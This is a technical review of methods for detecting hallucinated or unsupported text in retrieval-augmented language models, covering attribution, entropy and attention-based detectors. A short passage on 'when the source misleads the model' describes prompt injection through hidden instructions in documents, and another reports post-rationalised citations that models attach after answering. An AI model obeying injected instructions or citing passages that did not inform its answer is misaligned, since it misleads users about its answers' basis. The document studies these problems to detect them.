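*CORTEX* compares a model's internal states instead of its probabilities. An open model reads the question, the documents and the answer, then reads the question and answer again without the documents. The answer may have been written by another model. At each answer token, CORTEX subtracts the final-layer state in the second run from the state in the first. A small neural network trained on labelled answers turns the difference into a score.

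A token can also depend on the source indirectly. For example, a summary might give both dates from the notice and then add that the library will be shut for about seven weeks. The dates remain in the summary when the notice is removed, so removing it hardly affects "seven". CORTEX therefore takes an attention-weighted average of the changes at earlier answer tokens and subtracts it from the change at the current token. The network receives both the original change and the remainder. A final step smooths the scores, because neighbouring tokens usually have the same label.

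The table shows how well CORTEX finds unsupported tokens in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, as a range across three reading models. SAPLMA and RAGLens are older detectors that use internal states from only the run with the documents. Average precision summarises the precision–recall curve.

| Detector | AUROC, unsmoothed | AUROC, smoothed | Average precision, unsmoothed | Average precision, smoothed |
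|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORTEX | 0.899–0.916 | 0.924–0.937 | 0.486–0.534 | 0.547–0.594 |
| RAGLens | 0.888–0.908 | 0.927–0.930 | 0.424–0.458 | 0.507–0.526 |
| SAPLMA | 0.882–0.888 | 0.916–0.923 | 0.389–0.418 | 0.491–0.508 |

The second run helps, but the first already contains most of the signal. With the same smoothing, RAGLens has a slightly higher AUROC than CORTEX on two of the three reading models. CORTEX still has higher average precision on RAGTruth, but on HalluRAG, a second dataset with labels from GPT-4o, RAGLens does better on two of the three models.

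The model that reads the answer can also be different from the one that wrote it. If GPT-4 answers from memory and the documents happen to say the same thing, Llama's internal states may still change in the way CORTEX associates with grounding. That change is good enough for judging whether the documents support the answer, but it is not evidence about what GPT-4 used.

### Finding the sentences that matter

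Removing the whole source cannot show which part of it influenced the model's output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) identifies that part by removing random parts of the source.

1. They split the source into sentences and make 32 reduced versions, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each version, they compute the probability p that the model gives to the original statement, and convert it to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)).
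3. They fit a linear model that predicts the logit from which sentences are present, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.
4. Each sentence's weight is its score.

Suppose "It will reopen on 20 June" has a probability of 0.90 whenever the notice's second sentence is present and 0.02 otherwise. The logits are 2.2 and −3.9, so the second sentence gets a weight of about 6.1, which the penalty reduces slightly, and the others get zero.

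Thirty-two versions can be enough even for a long source (one of the paper's examples has 98 sentences), because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell. ContextCite matched or beat averaged attention, gradients and text similarity on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama but did badly on Phi, much as ClinTrace worked on one model but not on another.

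Removing sentences can change the meaning of those that remain. If the notice loses its first sentence, the "It" in "It will reopen on 20 June" no longer refers to anything. ContextCite can also miss indirect grounding, such as the seven weeks in the earlier example, because it leaves the preceding part of the answer in place.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces this indirect influence. It divides the influence on each generated token into shares that add up to one, then follows the shares back to the prompt. Suppose 0.2 of the influence on "seven" comes directly from the notice and 0.8 from the dates in the summary, and 0.9 of the influence on those dates comes from the notice. The notice's total share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, whereas a direct measure would give 0.2. On small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, tracing influence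 this way improved the faithfulness of existing attribution methods by up to 40 per cent on average. The method ignores tokens that make the output less likely, so it can't show when part of a source counted against what the model wrote.

### Training attention to predict removal effects

Attention weights are much cheaper to obtain than 32 extra runs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, asked whether they could predict what removal would do. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head h a coefficient θ and scores a part of the source by a weighted sum:

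score = Σ θₕ × (attention from head h to that part)

AT2 learned its coefficients from 2,000 training examples by hiding random parts of each source from the model 32 times and fitting the scores to the resulting changes in probability. It then predicted removal effects about as well as a separate model fitted to many removals for each new answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Lookback Lens, which learns from labels of unsupported text, lost much of its accuracy on 8-token windows when the task changed. Learning to predict removal effects may transfer between tasks more easily than learning to predict support.

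The result supports the sceptics' claim that averaged attention is an unreliable guide to influence. But the individual heads' weights evidently contain a good deal of information about which parts of the source matter, which averaging loses. This counts against the broad claim that attention cannot explain an output, at least if explaining it means predicting how removing parts of the source would change it. The sceptics can fairly reply that AT2 had to learn from thousands of removals which heads to rely on. Removal is still the standard, and attention is an approximation that takes less compute.

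AT2 is also limited in detecting unsupported text because its training rewards correlation between predicted and actual effects within each example, and correlation ignores scale. Its scores can therefore rank the sentences of the notice correctly without showing whether removing the top one would change the probability of "£40,000" a lot or hardly at all. Judging whether the notice supports that figure requires knowing whether any sentence had a large effect.

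### How far the source moves the model from its prior belief

Several 2026 papers turn the two-run comparison into a score for how much a model uses its context. *SCORE* (2026) removes one claim at a time from the retrieved text and divides the drop in the answer's probability, averaged over its tokens, by the original value. Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, instead measures how much of the model's initial uncertainty the source removes:

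NCU = (S_without − S_with) / S_without

Here S is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer, and NCU is normalised context utilisation. The result is limited to between 0 and 1. The two tokens from the notice show that the choice of formula matters.

| Token | With source | Without source | Log ratio | Relative drop (*SCORE*) | NCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20" | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.81 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
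| "books" | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

All three measures agree about "20". For "books", NCU is much higher than the others because the model started with so little uncertainty that a tiny improvement removed 29 per cent of it.

Dividing by a very small number can also produce absurd values. If a model's probability for the correct answer falls from 0.9999 to 0.5 when it reads a confusing passage, NCU is about −6,900 before the limits apply. In Or's tests, the average for GPT-4o-mini without the limits was −7,779, which Or describes as a mathematical artefact. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) avoids a related problem by treating its own ratio as invalid when even ideal evidence gives no advantage over having no evidence.

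Or tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. With the limits applied, average NCU was between 0.864 and 0.868 for the Qwen models and 0.777 for GPT-4o-mini. When the correct answer in each passage was then replaced with an invented name, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen kept to its prior answer in 35 per cent of cases, the 7-billion version in 33 per cent, the 72-billion version in 43 per cent and GPT-4o-mini in 47 per cent.

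Or concludes, on weak evidence, that larger and commercial models are more likely to override their sources. The threshold for a successful answer was a probability of only 0.05, so a model could give 0.06 to the old answer and 0.90 to the invented name and still appear to override the passage. A large model may also have recognised the invented names as forgeries, as Or accepts. The study covers only short answers from models released in 2024, and one commercial model cannot represent the rest. NCU also requires the correct answer, so it can be used to compare models but not to assess answers nobody has checked.

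### Dependence is not the same as support

If removing the source changes the output substantially, the model used the source. But the source may not support what the model wrote, and it can fully support a statement even when removing it has no effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports it.

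| | Removal has a large effect | Removal has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| The notice supports it | "It will reopen on 20 June" | "books", which the model could have guessed |
| The notice does not support it | "It will reopen on 3 May", copied from the wrong place | "The repairs will cost £40,000" |

Someone who wants grounded text wants everything in the top row. A removal test separates the columns.

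#### When removing support changes nothing

Prior knowledge is the obvious reason for a small effect. The notice supports "books" whether or not the model needed it, so flagging the word for its low log ratio would be a false alarm.

Lei and Liu (2026), in *SELD*, measured how often an answer stays the same when its evidence is removed. They deleted a sentence that annotators had marked as evidence and, separately, an unmarked sentence of the same length. In 63 to 78 per cent of such pairs, neither deletion changed the model's answer. Among unchanged answers in their main test, deleting the evidence lowered the answer's probability more than deleting the other sentence in only 53.9 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. This is a serious problem for the log ratio, because that drop is the log ratio averaged over the answer's tokens.

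The researchers examined 751 pairs in which the answer stayed the same after the deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of a linking fact. The model could answer correctly without any context in just 87 of them, so memory explained few of these cases. Other clues in the text, or guessing, must account for many of the rest.

Lei and Liu's SELD, a more sensitive comparison, is one minus the correlation between the model's scores for every token in the vocabulary before and after the deletion. It picked out the evidence deletion in 82.7 per cent of pairs. Excluding the 1,000 most likely tokens made almost no difference, so the evidence affected how the model ranked words it was unlikely to write. SELD is a better test of whether the source had an effect, but it does not test whether the source supports the answer. It also compares edits to the same text, so using it to compare different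 questions would need further calibration.

Repetition causes a different failure. If the notice gave the reopening date twice, a test that removes one sentence at a time would find no source for it. ContextCite handles two copies better because its random versions of the notice omit both about a quarter of the time. With five copies, only about one version in 32 would omit them all. *CUE-R* (2026) found a related effect in Qwen3 8B and GPT-5.2. On questions that draw on two passages, removing both did far more damage than removing either one.

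#### When the source misleads the model

The notice might raise the probability of "3" after "It will reopen on" from 0.01 to 0.10 just because 3 May appears in it. The log ratio would then be 2.3, although the notice contradicts the claim. The ultrasound error that Niu and colleagues found, in which every number came from the source, would probably look just as dependent on the source.

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document to control the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential part of the source more than 95 per cent of the time. ContextCite is therefore a good way to find such attacks, but a detector that used influence as its measure of grounding would count the attacker's answer as grounded.

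#### Citations that support but did not contribute

A model that cites its sources can write an answer first and then attach a passage that fits. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, called this post-rationalisation and found that up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful in this sense. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing test and found a much lower rate, about one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Training search agents with rewards for correct answers did not reduce the rate.

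Researchers can combine removal, which measures a text's influence, with a separate check of whether the text supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the source sentences that most influenced an answer, then asked the model whether those sentences showed the answer to be correct. This predicted correctness better than asking the same question with the whole source.

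### The cost in model runs

Comparing a model's probabilities with and without the source takes one extra pass over the finished answer. This pass usually takes little compute, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once. CORTEX needs two passes through its reading model, as well as labelled data to train its classifier.

Locating the influential sentences takes more computation. Removing each sentence in turn takes 98 passes for a source of 98 sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds this up by substituting a smaller model and by testing groups of sentences before single ones, but loses some accuracy. ContextCite needs 32 passes, which can run in parallel and be reused for every statement in the answer.

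AT2 takes about 64,000 passes to train and then less than half a pass per answer. If the model stays the same, AT2 will have used fewer passes in total than ContextCite after roughly 2,000 answers.

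## Does low entropy mean the text came from the source?

Xu and colleagues found lower entropy where a summary repeated a pair of words from its article. Inferring the reverse, that low-entropy text came from the source, is reliable only if little else lowers entropy. Suppose half the tokens in a summary come from the source, and entropy is low at 80 per cent of these and 50 per cent of the rest. Then only about 62 per cent of the low-entropy tokens come from the source. High entropy is likewise a weak sign of invention if it is also common in grounded text.

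### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for questions that a model could answer correctly but sometimes got wrong with high certainty. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, applied the same procedure to more kinds of prompt.

1. They ask the model a question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with random sampling. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six replies match the correct one exactly.
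2. They put different wording in front of the question, ask it again, and keep the cases that the model now gets wrong.
3. They measure how certain the model was of each wrong answer.

By this test, each model in *HACK* knew the answers to about two-thirds of the questions from TriviaQA and one-third of those from Natural Questions. Fewer than 6 per cent of questions got between one and five right answers.

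The new wording could be innocuous. One prompt in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* was written as a child's request for help with a school project. In *HACK*, Llama 3.1 8B could correctly name the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when prompted to give truthful and meticulously accurate responses. Models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 14 per cent of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly, depending on the model, dataset and prompt.

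Six correct answers might not prove that a model knows something, so Simhi and colleagues checked the distinction between known and unknown questions in *HACK*. They steered the models by shifting their internal states in the average direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13 to 21 per cent of errors on known questions and only 5 to 7 per cent on unknown ones.

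Both papers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. None of these is output entropy, although a very probable first token usually means low entropy at that step. For each measure, the researchers decided which answers counted as certain by using the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In *HACK*, between 9 and 43 per cent of the errors on known questions counted as certain. For the base version of Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, the share was 40 per cent by first-token probability and 20 per cent by semantic entropy.

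In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, an answer can count as "certain" at a fairly low probability. In one test, the threshold for base Mistral was only 0.5, and about 20 per cent of its errors passed it. The instruction-tuned version gives stronger evidence of confident errors, because about 20 per cent of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. These percentages are shares of errors, not of all answers. If a model gets 10 per cent of known questions wrong and is certain in 40 per cent of those cases, confident errors make up 4 per cent of the known questions.

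The high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, base Mistral's high-certainty errors under different prompts overlapped by 41 per cent on average, compared with 14 per cent for random samples of its errors. The tests covered Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with and without instruction tuning, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The larger Gemma made its errors with at least as much certainty as the smaller one. These models are well behind current ones, so the percentages may not carry over.

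In these tests, models answered factual questions from memory, with no source to copy from. The tests show that low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer, which is a separate issue from whether the answer came from a source. They also show that a model can be very confident with nothing to copy, since the models were usually more certain of their correct answers than of their errors. In the library summary, for example, "books" would have low entropy with or without the notice.

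### When the passage itself is wrong

A source can also make a model confident of something false. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested Fanar 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B on 3,000 questions from two datasets that supply supporting passages. Each model answered every question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with a misleading version, which GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to include plausible errors.

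With the misleading passage, the models answered many questions wrong nearly every time. Zhou and colleagues then selected the questions that a model usually answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with the misleading one. On these questions, the misleading passage tended to lower the model's uncertainty, even though it conflicted with the model's own knowledge. The drop was clearest in Gemma, while the average shift in Fanar was modest.

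Their measure of uncertainty is not entropy, however. It uses the raw scores a that the model gives its K highest-scoring tokens before softmax:

uncertainty = K / Σ(a + 1)

Entropy depends only on the differences between scores, while this measure also depends on their size. If two tokens score 20 and 18, the uncertainty is 2/40, or 0.05, and softmax over the two gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If they score 40 and 38, the uncertainty halves, but the probabilities and entropy stay the same. The comparison also used only the most certain tokens in each response, so it could miss an uncertain word elsewhere.

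In the paper's opening example, the two measures would agree. When asked who the US president was, Qwen began its answer with "Joe", which scored about 5 points more than the second-highest token. After reading that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it began with "Ol", which led by about 13 points. A larger lead concentrates probability on one token, which lowers entropy. One example can't show how often this happens.

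An answer that repeats a false passage is still grounded, like a reopening date copied from a misprinted notice. The study is therefore evidence against using low entropy as a sign that an answer is true, but low entropy could still be a sign that the answer was copied from the source. Copying probably explains the errors, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure it, since the labels recorded only whether an answer was right.

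Other evidence makes copying more plausible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when nothing in the prompt called up the model's own answer, four of five models followed a conflicting passage almost regardless of how certain they were of that answer. They did so 97 to 100 per cent of the time when their certainty was low and 94 to 99 per cent when it was high. The paper also notes that an incoherent substitution signals that a passage is implausible, while a fluent false passage does not. This may be why Or found much more resistance after replacing correct answers with invented names.

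### Grounded text with high entropy

Entropy can be high simply because several wordings suit the source, as Xiao and Wang's division of entropy shows. Semantic entropy accounts for some of this variety, but not at the first word of a summary, because an opening such as "From" or "Roof" isn't yet a claim.

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, propose another reason, which applies even to text that a model copies. It involves induction heads, which continue patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model has just written "A", an induction head attends to "B" and makes it more likely. After "It will reopen on", such a head could attend to "20" in the notice. To find these heads, the researchers gave each model the same random sequence twice in a row and measured how strongly each head attended to the token it should copy next. They then studied the five strongest.

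They used attention sinks to judge whether these heads were active. For each head, they averaged the attention it gave to each earlier token over the whole response, and called the highest average the head's SinkRate. A head that always gives 0.9 of its attention to the same line break has a SinkRate of 0.9. A head that copies ten different tokens in turn has a SinkRate of only about 0.1, because its attention is spread over all ten. A high SinkRate therefore suggests that an induction head is idle.

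#### Two opposite effects on entropy

Unsupported responses had higher SinkRates than grounded ones in all four settings tested, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.73. To test whether the induction heads help produce correct answers, Kuleshova and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with average values. They used correct answers from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, and kept only those for which the induction heads had been most active. The correct answer became less likely and entropy rose, both by more than when they did the same to five random heads. In these cases, the induction heads make the correct answer more likely and lower entropy.

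Entropy neurons, a small number of units in the last feed-forward layer, have the opposite effect. They enlarge the model's running state in directions that hardly affect the ranking of tokens. The model then divides the state by its size, which shrinks all the token scores together. For example, three tokens with scores of 4, 2 and 0 have an entropy of 0.44 nats. Halving the scores to 2, 1 and 0 keeps the same ranking but raises the entropy to 0.83 nats.

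Stolfo and colleagues suggested in 2024 that induction heads activate these neurons, but tested only artificial repetition and short repeated phrases. Kuleshova and colleagues found the same link in answers based on passages.

- Most of the entropy neurons were more active when the induction heads were more active.
- Disabling the induction heads typically reduced the neurons' activity in all three models tested, while disabling random heads made little difference.
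- Disabling the 30 strongest entropy neurons lowered entropy, while disabling 50 random neurons in the same layer barely changed it.

The experiments support each step in this mechanism but don't establish how much it matters. Disabling the induction heads raised entropy overall, so on balance the heads lower entropy on these correct answers, and the entropy neurons reverse only part of that reduction. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this partial reversal helps explain why grounded answers can look uncertain. A direct test would disable the neurons and check whether entropy becomes a better detector of invented content, but their ablations measured only the change in entropy.

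Entropy neurons may also discourage copying from the context. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement followed by its opening words, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, normally completed this with "English", but it wrote "Japanese" when the researchers disabled 12 entropy neurons.

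Such switches were rare. Disabling the neurons moved 0.4 per cent of Phi-1.5's answers from memory to the false statement, compared with 0.2 per cent for random neurons. The effect was larger when the model had originally given some third answer (2.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for random neurons). Tighidet and colleagues give corresponding figures of 6.2 per cent for Llama 3 8B and between 2 and 3.3 per cent for two older models. Shrinking every score equally would never change which token ranks first, so the neurons must also affect the ranking slightly. The study supports a small role for the neurons in copying.

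#### Multiplying entropy by inactivity

Kuleshova and colleagues' repair lowers the entropy score when the induction heads are active:

INTRYGUE = SinkRate of the induction heads × entropy of the response

One version multiplies the heads' average SinkRate by the average token entropy. The other, which works better on long responses, multiplies the lowest SinkRate by the highest token entropy. Hypothetical values for the library summary show what the formula can and cannot correct.

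| Sentence | Entropy | SinkRate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It will reopen on 20 June" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| "The repairs will cost £40,000", written with uncertainty | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| "The repairs will cost £40,000", written with confidence | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| "It will reopen on 3 May", copied from the wrong place | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Entropy alone makes the correct reopening date look more suspicious than the uncertain invention. Multiplying entropy by SinkRate puts the two in the right order, but it can never raise a score, because SinkRate can't exceed 1. A confident invention therefore still scores low, and an error copied from the wrong place looks even safer than it did by entropy alone.

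INTRYGUE matched or beat the strongest alternatives in most of the researchers' tests. They illustrate how it removes false alarms with results from Qwen3 8B on CoQA. When entropy indicated an error but SinkRate indicated grounding, only 8.1 per cent of the answers were wrong. That figure is less striking than it sounds, because only 14.6 per cent of all the model's answers were wrong.

The repair can also add false alarms when a correct answer isn't a copy. On yes-or-no answers in CoQA, its false-alarm rate was 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 31 per cent for average entropy. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 40 and 38 per cent. Kuleshova and colleagues explain that such answers often need reasoning, so the induction heads stay idle. A grounded paraphrase could also cause false alarms, because the model may not need induction heads to write it. The formula can also score an active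 head as idle when the answer is very short. If the response is a single token, a head that gives 0.9 of its attention to the right word in the source has a SinkRate of 0.9, the same as an idle head.

### How uncertainty should respond to a document

Another way to test the entropy view is to add a document and see whether uncertainty changes as it should. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) set out five axioms for how it should change, assuming the document is accurate and does not contradict itself.

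The researchers tested Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on short factual questions, sampling ten answers per question. The last column of the table gives the average semantic entropy for Llama 2 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The researchers used a keyword search to find documents for the first four rules and chose irrelevant documents for the fifth.

| Answer after adding the document | What the document does | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy, before and after |
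|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Supports the answer | Fall | 3.78 → 3.21 |
| Unchanged | Contradicts the answer | Rise | 4.16 → 3.55 |
| Changed | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | Fall | 4.89 → 3.02 |
| Changed | Contradicts the new answer, supports the old | Rise | 4.15 → 3.55 |
| Unchanged | Is irrelevant | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

(This version of semantic entropy doesn't rescale the probabilities of the meaning groups to sum to one, so its values can be higher than in the original method.)

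Soudani and colleagues tested seven methods: entropy over sampled answers, semantic entropy, a version of each that gives more weight to tokens important to the meaning, and three measures of how similar the sampled answers are. In the PopQA tests with Llama 2, all seven satisfied the two rules for supporting documents, but none satisfied the two rules for contradicting documents. Average uncertainty fell in every case with contradicting documents, although some of the decreases were not statistically significant.

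The results for irrelevant documents were mixed. With Llama 2, the two weighted versions of entropy partly satisfied the rule, and no other method did. With Mistral, every method satisfied it on PopQA, but not on the other two datasets. Satisfying the rule meant only that the researchers found no significant change.

Averages over all questions, including those whose answer changed, suggest that almost any document lowers uncertainty. On PopQA, Llama 2's entropy over sampled answers fell from 1.29 without a document to 1.11 with an irrelevant one and 0.34 with a relevant one. Mistral's fell from 1.51 to 0.94 and 0.51 respectively. An irrelevant document can also change the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2024 test in which six models disregarded a learned answer in more than 60 per cent of cases when given any context, relevant or not. Low entropy in a RAG system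 may therefore partly reflect the presence of a document, whatever it contains.

The two rules about contradiction matter most for detecting unsupported text, but Soudani and colleagues tested them indirectly. In the main analysis, they treated the document as contradicting any wrong answer. The search may have found a document unrelated to the question, which would leave a wrong answer unsupported but not contradicted. They got similar results when a text classifier compared the documents with the answers, but the classifier counted neutral documents as supporting. When they supplied a relevant document chosen by hand, semantic entropy still fell for unchanged wrong answers, from 4.39 to 4.11, but the fall was not significant.

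The paper's correction multiplies uncertainty by a factor that depends on how far the document supports the answer. In the best version, a separate fact-checking model, MiniCheck, judges the support. The factor is 0.20 if the answer is unchanged and the document fully supports it, and 1.15 if the document gives it no support. With documents from a different search method, this correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for predicting correct answers on PopQA from 0.64 to 0.72. Support for the final answer has a weight of 0.90, far more than anything else, so the correction relies mainly on a direct check against the document.

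### Requests for citations

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters 100 questions with known answers and 100 without, including questions about invented people and future events. Entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.757 overall, but they report that invented references had lower entropy than real ones. They explain that a model can fluently produce a familiar form such as "Smith et al., 2024", while a real reference requires particular details.

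The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Mason and Anand give no entropy figures for citations, and their list of questions includes 25 about fabricated references but no matching set about real ones. Two of their captions also conflict on the general pattern, with one associating fabrication with high entropy and the other with low entropy. The models had no source to work from, so the test doesn't show what happens when a model cites a document in its input.

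Mason and Anand also point out that a refusal such as "I don't know" can have entropy as low as a confident correct answer. As models learn to refuse questions they can't answer, more of their low-entropy text will make no claim.

### A test with the same claim and three sources

A better experiment would measure entropy on the same claim while changing only the source. The model could read one version of the library notice that gives 20 June as the reopening date, one that omits the date, and one that gives 27 June. It would then continue from "It will reopen on" while researchers record the entropy and the probability of "20". If the entropy view is right about the first two cases, the results might look like this.

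| Reopening date in the notice | Most likely next token | Entropy | Probability of "20" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June | "20", at 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| None | Four dates, at 0.25 each | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| 27 June | "27", at 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Even with this favourable result, entropy would not distinguish the supporting notice from the contradicting one, because it is the same for both. The probability of "20" does distinguish them, but only for someone who already has a claim to check. If the model wrote "20" despite the notice that says 27 June, the entropy could be just as low.

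The experiment would need to include both facts the model knows well and facts it could learn only from the source, since the model's memory of a well-known fact could keep entropy low in all three cases. The version without a date should contain unrelated text of the same length, because merely adding a document can lower entropy. The experiment should also include both paraphrases and copied dates.

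Soudani and colleagues came close to this design, but their supported and contradicted answers were to different questions. Zhou and colleagues asked the same questions with a correct passage, a misleading passage and no passage, but didn't measure entropy. If entropy stayed low when the source no longer supported a claim, low entropy could not show that the claim came from the source.

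## Does attending to the right passage mean using it?

A model can attend to the sentence that gives the library's reopening date and still write a different date, if something else in the model has more influence on the output. Sun and colleagues developed ReDeEP to investigate how this happens. They studied Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth and assumed that each source was accurate and relevant, so that any errors would come from the model.

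### ReDeEP's two scores

The external context score is meant to capture whether a head attends to the right part of the source and whether the model retains the information there. Sun and colleagues calculate it for each head and each generated token as follows.

1. They take the 10 per cent of source tokens that receive the most attention from the head.
2. They average the model's final-layer states at those tokens.
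3. They compute the cosine similarity between this average and the final-layer state at the generated token. The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Unlike the lookback ratio, this score does not depend on how much total attention the source receives. The score uses the 10 per cent of source tokens that receive the most attention from a head, so it can be high even if the head gives nearly all its attention to an attention sink.

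The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. It relies on the logit lens, a technique that converts an intermediate state into next-token probabilities as if it were the final one. Sun and colleagues do this just before and just after the layer, which gives two distributions, P and Q, and take the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q / M)

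Here M is the average of P and Q. The score is zero if the layer changes nothing and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, if the two distributions have no tokens in common. If a layer lowers the probability of "20" from 0.9 to 0.1 and raises that of "3" from 0.1 to 0.9, the score is about 0.37. It would also be 0.37 if the layer made the opposite change and corrected an error, so the score measures how much the layer changed the prediction but not whether the change was an improvement.

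### Higher scores in grounded responses

Sun and colleagues compared average scores for RAGTruth responses with and without errors. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher external context score on the grounded responses. The difference tended to be larger in heads that behave like copying heads (correlation 0.41). In contrast, the later feed-forward layers had higher parametric knowledge scores on responses that contained unsupported text.

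The near-unanimity of the heads is weaker evidence than it seems, because for any one token, all 1,024 scores compare the same final-layer state with parts of the same source. If grounded responses simply resemble their sources more than unsupported ones do, they might score higher with almost any selection of source tokens. Repeating the calculation with randomly chosen source tokens would show how much the attention contributes. This check is worth running because a plain similarity score matched or beat attention in the clinical tests by Yan and colleagues.

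Another comparison was between the unsupported responses and grounded responses to questions that the model could also answer correctly without the source. The grounded responses had higher external context scores and lower parametric knowledge scores, which Sun and colleagues take as support for their account. Yet if the parametric score measured reliance on memory, one might expect it to be high when the model has the answer in memory. The comparison cannot settle whether the score measures this, because the two groups differ both in whether the model knew the answer and in whether the response was right.

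### Altering the heads and the feed-forward layers

To look for a causal link, Sun and colleagues altered the model and measured the probability it then assigned to the grounded responses. In one experiment, they replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random numbers. In another, they multiplied by ten the output of the five feed-forward layers most closely associated with errors. For comparison, they made the same changes to neighbouring heads and layers.

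Both changes affected the likelihood of the grounded responses significantly more than the comparison changes did. This agrees with the evidence from masking retrieval heads that some heads are needed to get facts from a source. But the result doesn't show that ordinary errors begin in the same places. Scrambling the heads that copy should make copied text less likely whatever usually causes errors, and a tenfold increase is far outside a layer's normal range. The experiments also used existing responses, so they did not test whether the altered model would write unsupported text.

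### Combining the scores and correcting the model

ReDeEP subtracts one score from the other:

hallucination score = α × (parametric scores of the chosen layers) − β × (external scores of the chosen heads)

The paper calls this a regression, but the researchers fixed α at 1 and used validation data to choose β and the number of heads and layers. The token-by-token version used one head and ten layers for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, and three heads and 30 layers for Llama 3 8B. On the Llama 2 model, the AUROC was 0.723 for the external context score alone, 0.695 for the parametric score alone, and 0.733 for the two together, so combining them added little.

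A second version divides the source and the response into chunks. For each response chunk, it finds the source chunk that received the most attention, then uses a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar the two are. This version uses attention only to choose which chunks to compare.

Sun and colleagues also proposed a correction called Add Attention Reduce FFN (AARF). When a token's hallucination score passes a threshold, AARF multiplies the output of the chosen copying heads by a number above 1 (5 on RAGTruth) and the output of the chosen feed-forward layers by a number below 1 (0.2 on RAGTruth). They had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers written with and without AARF, and report that it reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent".

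### When attention finds the passage and the answer is still wrong

A low external context score could mean that a head attended to the wrong passage, or that the model attended to the right one but failed to keep the information. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases. They took RAGTruth responses in which Llama 2 7B had made errors and split each source into passages. They found the passage that received the most attention on average while the model wrote the unsupported words, and asked GPT-4o whether this passage gave evidence of a conflict with the response.

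GPT-4o classified the model as attending to the right passage in 77.5 per cent of cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model usually attends to the right passage but loses the information afterwards.

If the percentages are even roughly right, they show that a model can attend to the relevant passage and still produce ungrounded text. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the paper gives no sample size. The same percentages could come from 31 cases out of 40, which would mean a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

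The 77.5 per cent figure also has no baseline. Some passage always receives the most attention, and if a short source splits into three passages, a random choice would find the relevant one a third of the time. A comparison with grounded text would be more important. If the most-attended passage were also relevant in 77.5 per cent of grounded cases, its location would not indicate whether the model was making an error.

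GPT-4o's task may also have inflated the figure. The prompt gave it the unsupported words, the type of conflict and the reason for the label, then asked whether the passage could support the conflict it had just been told about. That question makes sense for "It will reopen on 3 May", which a sentence in the notice contradicts, but it makes little sense for additions such as the £40,000, the more common kind of error, because no passage mentions a cost.

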